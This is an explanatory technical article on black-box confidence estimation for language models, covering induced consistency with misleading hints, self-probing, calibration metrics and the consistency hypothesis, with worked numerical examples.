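# Induced consistency and self-probing: estimating a language model's confidence from its text alone

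## Confidence scores and what an outsider can see of a model

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100%) attached to a language model's answer and meant to track the chance that the answer is correct. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, write right and wrong answers in much the same fluent prose, so the wording gives little sign of which is which. Engineers with access to a model's internal numbers can compute a score from them, but most people see only the text. Induced consistency and self-probing are two ways of getting a score from that text. In induced consistency, the user repeats the question with a misleading hint and counts how often the model still gives the same answer. In self-probing, the user shows the model its own answer in a new session and asks how likely it is to be right. Judging either method requires knowing roughly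 how a model produces text, how much of that process providers let customers see, and what makes one score better than another.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this a hundred or more times to write a paragraph.

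Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it applies the softmax. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for programmers who use the company's Grok models, lists a temperature range of 0 to 2.

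Random draws are the main reason the same question can get different answers on different days. One different token early on changes the text that every later step builds on, and a model that opens with "No" will usually go on to argue for no. Customers cannot always remove this variation. xAI lets them fix a seed, the number that initializes the random draws, but promises only a best effort at identical results and advises them to watch for changes in its backend.

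### Why a likely sentence need not be true

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product is a poor confidence score.

A string's probability can understate a model's confidence in an answer because many wordings share a meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris," "It's Paris," and "The capital of France is Paris." If a model gave these three strings 40%, 30% and 25%, its total probability for Paris would be 95%, yet no single string would score above 40%. Longer strings also tend to score lower because their token probabilities are multiplied together. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, so a long correct sentence can score below a short wrong one. According to Lin and colleagues, correcting for length helps only partly. They also warn that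 if long answers are wrong more often, a score that mostly tracks length will look as if it detects errors.

A false sentence can also consist entirely of likely tokens, because a token's probability measures how well it continues the text, not whether the finished claim is true. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows," in which every word follows naturally from the ones before.

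Writing out reasoning before answering makes this worse, because the probability of the final answer depends on everything the model has already written, including its mistakes. If a faulty derivation has just arrived at 42, the token "42" in the closing line will have a probability close to 1, mostly because the model is copying its own conclusion.

Token probabilities are still useful for estimating confidence. Researchers can add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, or ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and read off the probability of the label "True", a measure known as P(True). Both methods require access to the probabilities.

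### What the providers return in 2026

Programmers reach commercial models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a response. Some APIs can also return the logarithms of the token probabilities, called logprobs. Black-box access means having only the returned text, without the probabilities, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) or the weights (the numbers set during training).

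In 2023, Xiong and colleagues argued for black-box scores because services such as GPT-4 gave customers only text. They added that token probabilities miss the meaning of a claim, and that retraining a model to report its uncertainty takes more computing power than many researchers have. Access to token probabilities improved for a while. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform.

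Google later stopped returning logprobs for newer Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The answer there was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", which does not cover Gemini 4. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted the error message now returned for requests that had worked until that day.

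OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the logprobs and temperature settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not `none`. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol have no `none` setting, so neither returns token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the restriction does not apply when they do. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested the previous generation and got logprobs from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, along with some server errors when they requested several alternative tokens. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off.

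xAI ignores a request for logprobs on grok-4.20 and every newer model, and does so without an error message. In Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a layer for running code written for OpenAI's models on Claude, logprobs are likewise on the list of ignored fields. Access is better with models whose weights are public. DeepInfra, a company that hosts models for other people's programs, returns the log probability of each token and up to 20 alternatives at each position, and anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can read everything.

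Providers are also restricting control over temperature. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a non-default temperature, as it already did for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the reasoning mode that is on by default, accepts the setting, but it has no effect. A customer can still ask the same question twenty times and compare the answers, but only at the degree of randomness the provider has chosen. DeepSeek returns the model's written reasoning, whereas Anthropic omits it from Opus 5's responses by default and supplies a summary on request. A confidence score that has to work across the leading models should therefore require only the answers.

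### Judging a score: one set of ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and some method gives each answer a score. Five answers get 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five get 0.6, and two are right.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of all the answers scored 0.8, 80% should be right. The scores in the table are too high in both rows. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups with similar scores, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here that gives

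ECE = (5/10 × 0.1) + (5/10 × 0.2) = 0.15,

where 0 would be perfect.

Discrimination is a separate virtue, the ability to put right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half. With six right answers and four wrong ones there are 24 pairs to compare. Each of the four right answers at 0.9 beats the three wrong ones at 0.6 and ties with the wrong one at 0.9, for 3.5 points apiece and 14 in all. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 loses to the wrong one at 0.9 and ties with the other three, for 1.5 points apiece and 3 in all. So

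AUROC = (14 + 3) / 24 ≈ 0.71,

where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If every answer instead gets a score of 0.6, the model's average accuracy on the ten questions, there is one group whose average score and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. But all 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. These scores are perfect by the most common measure of calibration, but they cannot be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information about which answers to trust.

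Poor calibration is easy to fix. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the order of the answers has not changed. Anyone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can fix calibration this way, at least for new questions that resemble the old ones. No relabelling that keeps the order can raise the AUROC, so a method with a good AUROC and a bad ECE is usually more promising than one with a good ECE and a bad AUROC.

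The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome, (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where cᵢ is the score of answer i and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The original scores get 0.225, the constant 0.6 gets 0.24, and the relabelled scores get 0.20.

Ten answers are far too few for real use, since a single answer changes the accuracy of its row by 20 percentage points. Even with a large sample, the ECE depends on how many groups the researcher makes and where the boundaries fall, and Lin and colleagues report that these choices can change which method scores best. ECE figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers grouped answers the same way.

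### The two simplest text-only scores

The obvious way to get a confidence score from a black-box model is to ask for one. The number the model writes in reply is its stated confidence, usually called verbalized confidence in the literature. In the plainest version that Xiong and colleagues tried, they prompt the model to read the question and give its answer and its confidence in that answer, with a note that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. This requires almost no extra computation. It also avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways, because the number concerns the answer's meaning. But the model generates the number as tokens, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that answers given with "90%" confidence are right nine times out of ten.

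Self-consistency instead estimates confidence from the model's behavior. The user asks a question once, then sends the identical prompt M more times with randomness on. The score is the share of new answers that match the original. If a model first gives 1912 as the year of some event, and five repeats give 1912, 1912, 1911, 1912 and 1912, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Someone has to decide what counts as a match, which is simple for years and multiple-choice letters but much harder for paragraphs. The score is also coarse, since five repeats allow only six possible values, and every extra repeat requires another call to the model. The method's worst weakness is that an error the model repeats every time gets a perfect 1.0.

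Induced consistency and self-probing each change one thing in these methods. Induced consistency adds a misleading hint to every repeat of the question, to test whether the answer changes. Self-probing asks for the confidence score in a separate session from the one that produced the answer.

### What people do with a score

A system can use a confidence score to decide when to abstain, which researchers call selective prediction. In the invented example, a system that answers only when the score is at least 0.9 answers five questions instead of ten, and its error rate falls from 40% to 20%. A stricter cutoff normally lowers the error rate but leaves more questions unanswered. AUROC is the relevant measure here because this trade-off depends only on the order of the scores.

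Calibration matters more when a system routes doubtful cases to a person, because the system has to weigh the score against costs. Suppose a human check costs $5 and always finds the truth, while a wrong answer that slips through costs $40. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5/40, or 12.5%. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, the system will calculate an expected loss of $4 and send them out unchecked. The actual expected loss is $8, so it should have paid for the check. In practice people make mistakes too, and Lin and colleagues note that methods that learn when to defer take the expert's error rate into account.

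A reviewer with limited time can use the scores to decide which answers to read first. A reviewer who has time for five of the ten answers and starts with the lowest scores will find three of the four errors, compared with an average of two when picking five at random. They will miss the fourth error because its score is 0.9.

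## How the two scores are computed

Both methods come from a paper on black-box confidence by Xiong and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2023, with a revised version in 2024. Anyone can run either method by hand in a chat window, but scoring more than a few answers takes a short program.

### Induced consistency

1. Ask the question at temperature 0 and write down the answer.
2. Pick a different answer at random and turn it into a hint, such as "Hint: I think the answer should be 1857."
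3. Open a new session and ask the same question at temperature 0, with the hint added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M hinted answers.
5. Count how many of them match the first answer and divide by M.

Write Ỹ for the first answer and Ŷᵢ for the answer to the i-th hinted prompt. The score is

C = (1/M) Σ 1{Ŷᵢ = Ỹ},

where 1{...} is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Self-consistency uses the same formula, and only the prompts differ. At temperature 0 an identical prompt should always get an identical answer, so any change must come from the hint.

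The hinted prompt contains the instructions, the question and the hint, but not the model's first answer, so the model is not being asked to defend or retract that answer. Replying "Are you sure? I think it was 1857" in the original conversation would be a different test, because the model's input would also include its first answer and any reasoning given with it.

Xiong and colleagues observe that confident people tend to stick to an answer when someone suggests another, while uncertain people are more likely to waver. They assume that a model's answers follow the same pattern. This is a large assumption, since a model may also change a well-founded answer just because the user suggested another.

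The twelve hints fall into three families. Weak claims are hesitant ("I vaguely remember the answer is"), strong claims are emphatic ("Undoubtedly the answer is"), and external-source hints cite an authority ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is"). The boundaries are a little arbitrary, since "I read online the answer is" counts as a weak claim even though it cites a source of sorts. Whichever hints a user picks, every question should get the same set. Otherwise a question given five emphatic hints could score lower than one given five hesitant ones, even if the model was equally sure of both answers.

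In step 2, a researcher with an answer key can make sure that every hint is wrong, but a user without one can only choose a hint that differs from the model's answer. If the model was right, every such hint is wrong, as intended. If the model was wrong on a question with four options, one of the three remaining options is right, so the hint may be the right answer. This does no harm, because the model will probably switch to the hint and the score will fall, as it should for a wrong answer.

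The 2024 version of the paper calls the method "misleading" sampling and groups it with two other ways of collecting several answers to one question: repeating the question unchanged, as in self-consistency, and paraphrasing it. The agreement formula also works with paraphrases.

Other researchers have changed the hint. *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty* (2024) describes a test in which the model answers each question three times: with no suggested answer, with the correct answer suggested, and with a wrong answer suggested. Each reply is either correct or incorrect, so the questions fall into 2³ = 8 categories. The test requires the correct answer in advance, so it cannot score a new question. The method in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) replaces the rival answer with an opening phrase for the reply, such as "I am not sure"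 or "It must be". The model continues from that phrase, and the method checks whether the result contradicts the original answer.

Many commercial models no longer let the user set the temperature to 0, so a hinted answer can differ from the first one because of the hint or because of random sampling. To separate the two causes, the user can also send the question M times without a hint. With M = 5, if all five unhinted answers match the first answer but only three of the hinted ones do, the hints probably made the difference. If three of five match in both sets, there is no sign that the hints had an effect. This control nearly doubles the number of calls.

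### Self-probing

Self-probing takes two sessions. In the first, the user asks a question and gets an answer. In the second, the user pastes in the question, adds the answer under the label "Possible Answer", and asks, "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" The user also instructs the model to reason concisely and then give its confidence as a number in a fixed format. The score is that number divided by 100.

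The prompt asks for the probability that the answer shown is correct, "not the one you think correct". This phrase is easy to lose when adapting the prompt. Without it, a model that works through the question again may reach a different answer and report 95% confidence in that one. A program that reads only the last line would then record 95% for the answer shown, which the model had just rejected.

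Xiong and colleagues again draw an analogy with people, who often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own because they become fixed on one line of thought. A more mechanical reason to start a new session is that a faulty derivation in the first one would also influence the confidence that the language model writes. The new session contains only the question and the final answer.

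There is also evidence that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer either in the user's message or in an earlier message from the model, then asked for a confidence percentage. Across six models with public weights, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, the percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer was in the model's message. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The prompt wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for part of the gap.

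Starting a new session does not remove this bias if the program presents the answer as a message from the model. The answer has to go in the user's message, as in the original self-probing prompt.

Several later studies use relatives of this prompt, and they differ in ways that could affect the score:

- The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes the answer as one the model gave before. It forbids any reasoning and offers ten classes of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
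- *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) converts ten such classes into the midpoints of their ranges, from 0.05 to 0.95. It asks for the confidence in a separate call, but for reasoning models it can show the model its earlier reasoning as well as the answer.
- The prompt in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) calls the text a "candidate answer" and asks for nothing except a whole number and a percent sign.
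- *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) runs its confidence prompt several times and takes the average.
- In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the model states its confidence in a second turn. The fresh chat is reserved for P(True), which the researchers read from token probabilities.

Telling the model that the answer is its own may bring back the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. Including the old reasoning is harder to judge, because it brings back the line of thought that the new session was supposed to remove but also gives the model more to check. An error in one step of a calculation is much easier to find when that step is written out. Using ten confidence classes keeps a model from defaulting to 95%, but the highest possible score is 0.95, so answers with a 91% and a 99% chance of being right get the same score.

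Small changes in the prompt's wording also change the scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took 99 fixed answers each from a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked for the confidence again with two equivalent prompts. One asked for the chance that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the chance that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Compared with their original prompt, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. A user who has tuned a cutoff with one prompt should therefore keep that prompt's exact wording.

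### One answer scored both ways

Suppose someone asks a model in which year the steamship *Great Eastern* was launched. The model answers 1858, with a stated confidence of 0.9. The user then sends five hinted prompts, each asking for an answer and a confidence, and gets these invented replies:

| Hint | New answer | Stated confidence | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I vaguely remember the answer is 1843 | 1858 | 0.9 | Yes |
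| I read online the answer is 1866 | 1858 | 0.8 | Yes |
| I am pretty sure the answer is 1849 | 1858 | 0.8 | Yes |
| My teacher tells me the answer is 1871 | 1858 | 0.7 | Yes |
| The textbook shows that answer is 1857 | 1857 | 0.6 | No |

Four of the five answers match, so induced consistency is 4/5 = 0.80.

This calculation ignores the stated confidences. Xiong and colleagues also propose formulas that use them. The one in the 2024 version, called Avg-Conf, weights each new answer by its stated confidence Cᵢ:

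C = Σ 1{Ŷᵢ = Ỹ} Cᵢ / Σ Cᵢ.

The stated confidences of the matching answers sum to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.2, and those of all five answers sum to 3.8, so the score is 3.2/3.8 ≈ 0.84. It is higher than 0.80 because the one answer that disagreed had the lowest stated confidence. The June 2023 version used a different hybrid formula, which gives 0.76 for the same replies.

In Avg-Conf, only the relative sizes of the stated confidences matter. If all five answers match, the score is 1.0 whether the stated confidences are all 95% or all 30%. When the stated confidences are all equal, the formula reduces to plain consistency. The formula does not use the confidence stated with the first answer, 0.9 here.

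Meyer and colleagues tried a simpler mixture, the average of the first answer's stated confidence and the share of repeats that agree with it. They used repeats without hints, but the same formula with the hinted answers would give (0.9 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. Five matches and a stated confidence of 30% would give 0.65, which seems a more sensible score for a model that always gives the same answer and always states low confidence in it.

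Different formulas have now given the same set of replies scores of 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.85. None of these is the single correct value, and a user who wants to compare answers has to use the same formula for all of them.

For self-probing, the user opens a new session, pastes in the question and "1858", and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. If the model replies that the first launch attempt failed in November 1857, that the ship finally floated at the end of January 1858, and that its confidence is 85, the self-probing score is 0.85.

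The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. The 0.80 is the share of hints that the answer 1858 survived, four out of five. It can be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right only if the score is well calibrated, which someone has to check against answers already marked. The 0.85 is meant as a probability, but it needs the same check because the model may habitually write numbers in the eighties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applies this rule even to P(True), treating it as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on marked questions.

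The replies also contain information that the scores leave out. The model kept its answer when hints named distant years and changed it only when the hint named the year before, so any doubt is between 1857 and 1858. The self-probing reply gives a possible reason for that doubt, the failed first attempt, which the user can quickly look up. If the user needs only the decade, an induced consistency of 0.80 understates how stable the answer is.

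### Deciding when two answers match

Xiong and colleagues told the model to put only the option letter or number in the answer field, which made answers easier to match. Matching names and sentences takes more care. Meyer and colleagues tidied the text of trivia answers and allowed for known alternative names, but their program still rejected "Hazell" where the reference answer was "James Hazell". When they checked the apparent errors by hand, they found that the program had wrongly rejected four of the DeepSeek model's answers and three of Claude's on 100 questions. They used the same matching rule to compute agreement between repeated answers.

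Each false mismatch lowers the score by 1/M. In the *Great Eastern* example, counting "January 1858" as a mismatch for "1858" would reduce induced consistency from 0.80 to 0.60, and a system with a cutoff of 0.7 would then withhold the answer.

A model given a hint will often mention it in order to reject it. The reply "The hint gives 1857, but the ship was launched in 1858" contains both years, so a program that searches the text for either one will find it. It is safer to require a final line that contains only the answer and to compare that line.

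For longer replies, researchers often use a natural language inference (NLI) model, usually a small model trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of AI agents, compares an agent's closing message with the closing messages from repeated runs. For each pair, the NLI model estimates the probability that the messages do not contradict each other, once in each direction, and the score is the average of these estimates. If the five comparisons in the ship example gave 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.10, the score would be 3.90/5 = 0.78. Such scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so they are less coarse than a count of matches.

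But two texts can avoid contradicting each other without giving the same answer. "It was launched in the 1850s" does not contradict "It was launched in 1858", and neither does "I don't know". A model that became vague when given a hint would therefore keep a high score, even though the hints are meant partly to reveal vagueness. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* uses a stricter method. It takes the difference between the NLI model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment, so whether a reply supports the original answer also counts. It also puts the question in front of both answers before comparing them, which helps with short answers because "1858" alone is not a claim that another text could entail.

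A language model can do the comparing instead. With the prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model is given one text as context and the other as an assertion, and answers yes or no to whether they are consistent. For induced consistency, it would be better to ask whether the two replies give the same answer to the question, because "consistent" can be read as leniently as "not contradictory". The user should also decide beforehand how to treat refusals. Counting them as mismatches fits the purpose of the test, since a model that answers without the hint but refuses with it has not kept its answer.

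### Finding wrong answers to suggest

A multiple-choice question supplies only a few wrong answers to use in hints. A question with four options has three alternatives to the model's answer, so a fourth hint must reuse one of them in different words. A yes-or-no question has only one alternative, so all M hints must use it.

Open questions have the opposite problem, because they have endless wrong answers and most of them are absurd. A model would keep almost any answer after a hint that the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1204, so right and wrong answers alike would score 1.0. In the worked example, the result depended heavily on how close the suggested year was. Five hints naming 1856, 1857 or 1859 might have produced a much lower score than the 0.80 in the table, even though the model knew exactly as much.

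The model itself can supply more plausible candidates. Xiong and colleagues tested a prompt called Top-K, which asks for the model's K best guesses and the probability of each. They used it to get stated confidences, but guesses that differ from the first answer would also make good hints. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes a similar method, DINCO, in which the model generates distractors, or wrong answers that look tempting. DINCO uses beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at once. Beam search relies on token probabilities, so someone with only the text would have to prompt the model for alternatives.

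Before using a candidate hint, the user should compare it with the first answer by the same rule that will later decide matches. Otherwise, "the winter of 1857–58" could pass as a rival to 1858 even though the two are compatible. The hint should also be the same kind of thing as the answer, such as a year for a year or a person for a person. Hints should be about equally tempting across questions, which is hard to arrange. If two answers both score 0.6, but one was tested against plausible hints and the other against implausible ones, the first is probably much more secure, but the score does not show it.

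### How many calls each score needs

| Score | Calls to a model | Calls when M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 1 |
| Self-probing | 2 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | 1 + M | 6 |
| Induced consistency, hints ready and matching automatic | 1 + M | 6 |
| Induced consistency, model supplies hints and judges matches | 2 + 2M | 12 |

All these figures include the call that produces the answer. The last row also includes one call that lists wrong answers to suggest and M calls that compare the replies.

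Some calls generate far more tokens than others. A model that reasons at length will do so again for every hinted prompt. If an answer takes 5,000 tokens and a self-probing reply takes 500, self-probing adds 10% to the number of tokens the model writes, while five hinted answers of the usual length add 500%. The delay is less of a problem, because the hinted prompts don't depend on one another and a program can send them all at once after it has the first answer.

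Even the second call that self-probing needs can be a drawback. Xiong and colleagues recommended the Top-K prompt to practitioners over self-probing partly because it gets an answer and a confidence in one call, though they combined it with repeated sampling.

A small M makes induced consistency noisy. Suppose a model would keep its answer under 80% of all the hints that a user might write. With five random hints, there is only a 41% chance of a score of exactly 0.8, a 33% chance of 1.0, and a 26% chance of 0.6 or less. The typical error is about 0.18 with five hints and 0.09 with twenty, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 answers and found that AUROC kept rising, but by less and less. On business ethics questions, ECE was best with about four. They attribute this to the small pool of misleading answers for those questions, since additional hints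 mostly repeated earlier suggestions.

M can also include the answer given without a hint. Xiong and colleagues count it this way in their experiment on the number of hints, so five responses there mean four hints. The agreement count should still exclude that first answer, because it always matches itself. Including it would give an answer that matched none of the four hinted responses a score of 0.2 instead of 0.

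## Why a stable answer should be a likelier one

A consistency score estimates how concentrated a model's answers are, without testing whether they are true. Suppose a model answers nine times out of ten that the *Great Eastern* floated in 1857. With enough repeats, its self-consistency score for 1857 will settle near 0.9, even if the correct year is 1858. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, calls most current methods unsupervised clustering because they measure how well a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct.

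Treating stability as a sign of truth requires the further assumption that right answers tend to agree with each other and wrong ones tend to differ. This is plausible for a launch year, because only one year is right and a model that is guessing could give many different wrong ones. It is less plausible for questions with a popular wrong answer, because the wrong answers can then agree too.

### Testing the assumption

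Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption into statements that a statistical test can reject. Their consistency hypothesis has three versions:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer resembles the other right answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does.
- Sim-Separate: right answers resemble one another more than wrong answers resemble one another.
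- Sim-Any: a right answer resembles all the other answers, right or wrong, more than a wrong answer does.

Only Sim-Any is of direct use for scoring, since anyone who could already tell right answers from wrong ones would not need a score.

The researchers collected 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They measured the similarity of each pair, mostly with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They then used a t-test to check whether the average similarity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It was, for all three versions and on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Sim-Any gap was about 0.22 on a scale from 0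 to 1. Single questions often gave too little evidence, so the researchers had to pool the answers to five or six questions at a time before 60% of the pools passed the test.

Some of this gap may come from the method. For question answering and summaries, the researchers counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so an oddly worded answer could look both wrong and unlike the rest. High temperatures can also produce garbled text that is both wrong and unlike the other answers. Xiao and colleagues did find a larger gap when they mixed temperatures than when they used only 0.25. The database queries are less affected by the wording problem, because the researchers judged them by running them, and the gap appeared there too.

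An answer's average similarity to the others, used as a confidence score, had an AUROC of 0.82 on conversational questions, 0.80 on trivia and 0.74 on database queries. P(True) scored lower, at 0.59, 0.68 and 0.54. The models were small and are now old, with 13 billion parameters for the questions and 34 billion for the queries. The hypothesis also held less well on two of the three query datasets for a model given extra training on database queries. Xiao and colleagues suggest that errors may vary less after such training. Commercial models get a lot of further training, so their errors may also vary less.

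### When scatter does not mean ignorance

A model's answers can also vary because the question has several good ones. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge aleatoric. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, and a model that has learned both may give each half the time. Its self-consistency score would then be about 0.5, the same as for a model that is uncertain whether the answer to another question is 1857 or 1858.

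*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much worse consistency scores do when a question doesn't have a single clear answer. It uses 539 matched sets of questions, each with one version that has a single right answer, one that has several, and one that lacks a detail the model would need to ask for. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when a score is no better than chance at picking answers to discard and 1 when it is perfect. Averaged over five models, a consistency score got 0.511 on the single-answer questions, 0.386 on those with several right answers, and 0.358 on a mix of the single-answer and underspecified questions.

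The underspecified questions cause the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and often kept to it, so their answers agreed even though nobody could have known which answer was right. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline, so the problem persists in newer models. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that existing scores work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

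Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not avoid this problem. Stated confidence scored 0.611 on single-answer questions, better than the consistency score, but fell to 0.262 on questions with several right answers.

### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

Repeating the same prompt more times cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because both can produce the same mix of answers, but changing the prompt might. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this, which *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes and adapts to computer code. The method is to ask the model a question, put its answer into the prompt, and ask again. If the model has learned the full range of good answers, adding one of them to the prompt should not change its next answer.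 If it is uncertain which answer is right, the earlier answer acts like new information and makes the next answer more likely to match it.

Take the two 50–50 cases. After seeing "Royalists" as an earlier answer, a model that knows both factions should still name each half the time. A model that is torn between 1857 and 1858 might instead repeat whichever year it has just seen 90% of the time. Mutual information measures this dependence. If q(y₁, y₂) is the probability of getting y₁ and then y₂, and q₁ and q₂ are the separate probabilities of each,

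I = Σ q(y₁, y₂) log₂ [q(y₁, y₂) / (q₁(y₁) q₂(y₂))].

For the factions, all four ordered pairs have probability 0.25, so I is 0. For the years, the two matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each, so I is about 0.53 bits.

This number is a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. Let p be the true distribution of answers, and assume that two true answers to the same question are independent, like the answers of two experts in separate rooms. The distance from the model's pairs of answers to the true pairs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), then splits exactly into three parts:

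KL(q ‖ p × p) = I + KL(q₁ ‖ p) + KL(q₂ ‖ p).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least I, whatever p is. Someone who doesn't know when the ship floated can still conclude that the model's pairs of answers are at least 0.53 bits from the true distribution.

The bound works in only one direction, so a low value doesn't show that the model is right. A model that always answers 1866, whatever is in the prompt, has a mutual information of 0 and is still wrong. A high value can also be misleading, because the distance depends on pairs of answers. A model that gives the right mix of answers when asked once, but copies anything it sees in its prompt, will still get a high value. The independence assumption also fails if the model treats the second prompt as a request for a different answer.

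The calculation also needs each answer's probability with and without the earlier answer in the prompt. Sharma and David could not apply it to OpenAI's latest models at the time because the API did not return log probabilities. Someone with only the text could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears, but would need many calls for each earlier answer.

On easy programming problems, Sharma and David found a correlation of −0.22 between mutual information and the share of tests that GPT-3.5's program passed. Grouping five programs by what they do and measuring the spread across groups gave a stronger correlation of −0.56, or −0.51 when they ignored the token probabilities. They suspect that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Mutual information may therefore not be worth the added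 complexity for questions with one right answer.

### When copying is a sign of ignorance

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show how to guarantee that copying reflects ignorance. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to each question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model is calibrated on such pairs, the variance of the true probability of an answer y, given what the model can distinguish, is

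V = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

Suppose the model gives heads a 50% chance. If the coin is known to be fair, seeing one toss land heads leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%, and V is 0. If the coin is known only to have either two heads or two tails, seeing one head raises that probability to 100%, and V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The guarantee depends on calibration over pairs, which the special training is meant to produce. An ordinary chat model hasn't had that training, so the guarantee may not hold for it.

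Ordinary models do show a weaker form of the effect. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with a new random answer each time. When the prompt included an answer, the model copied it for fixed-answer questions, even when the answer was wrong, and ignored it for random ones.

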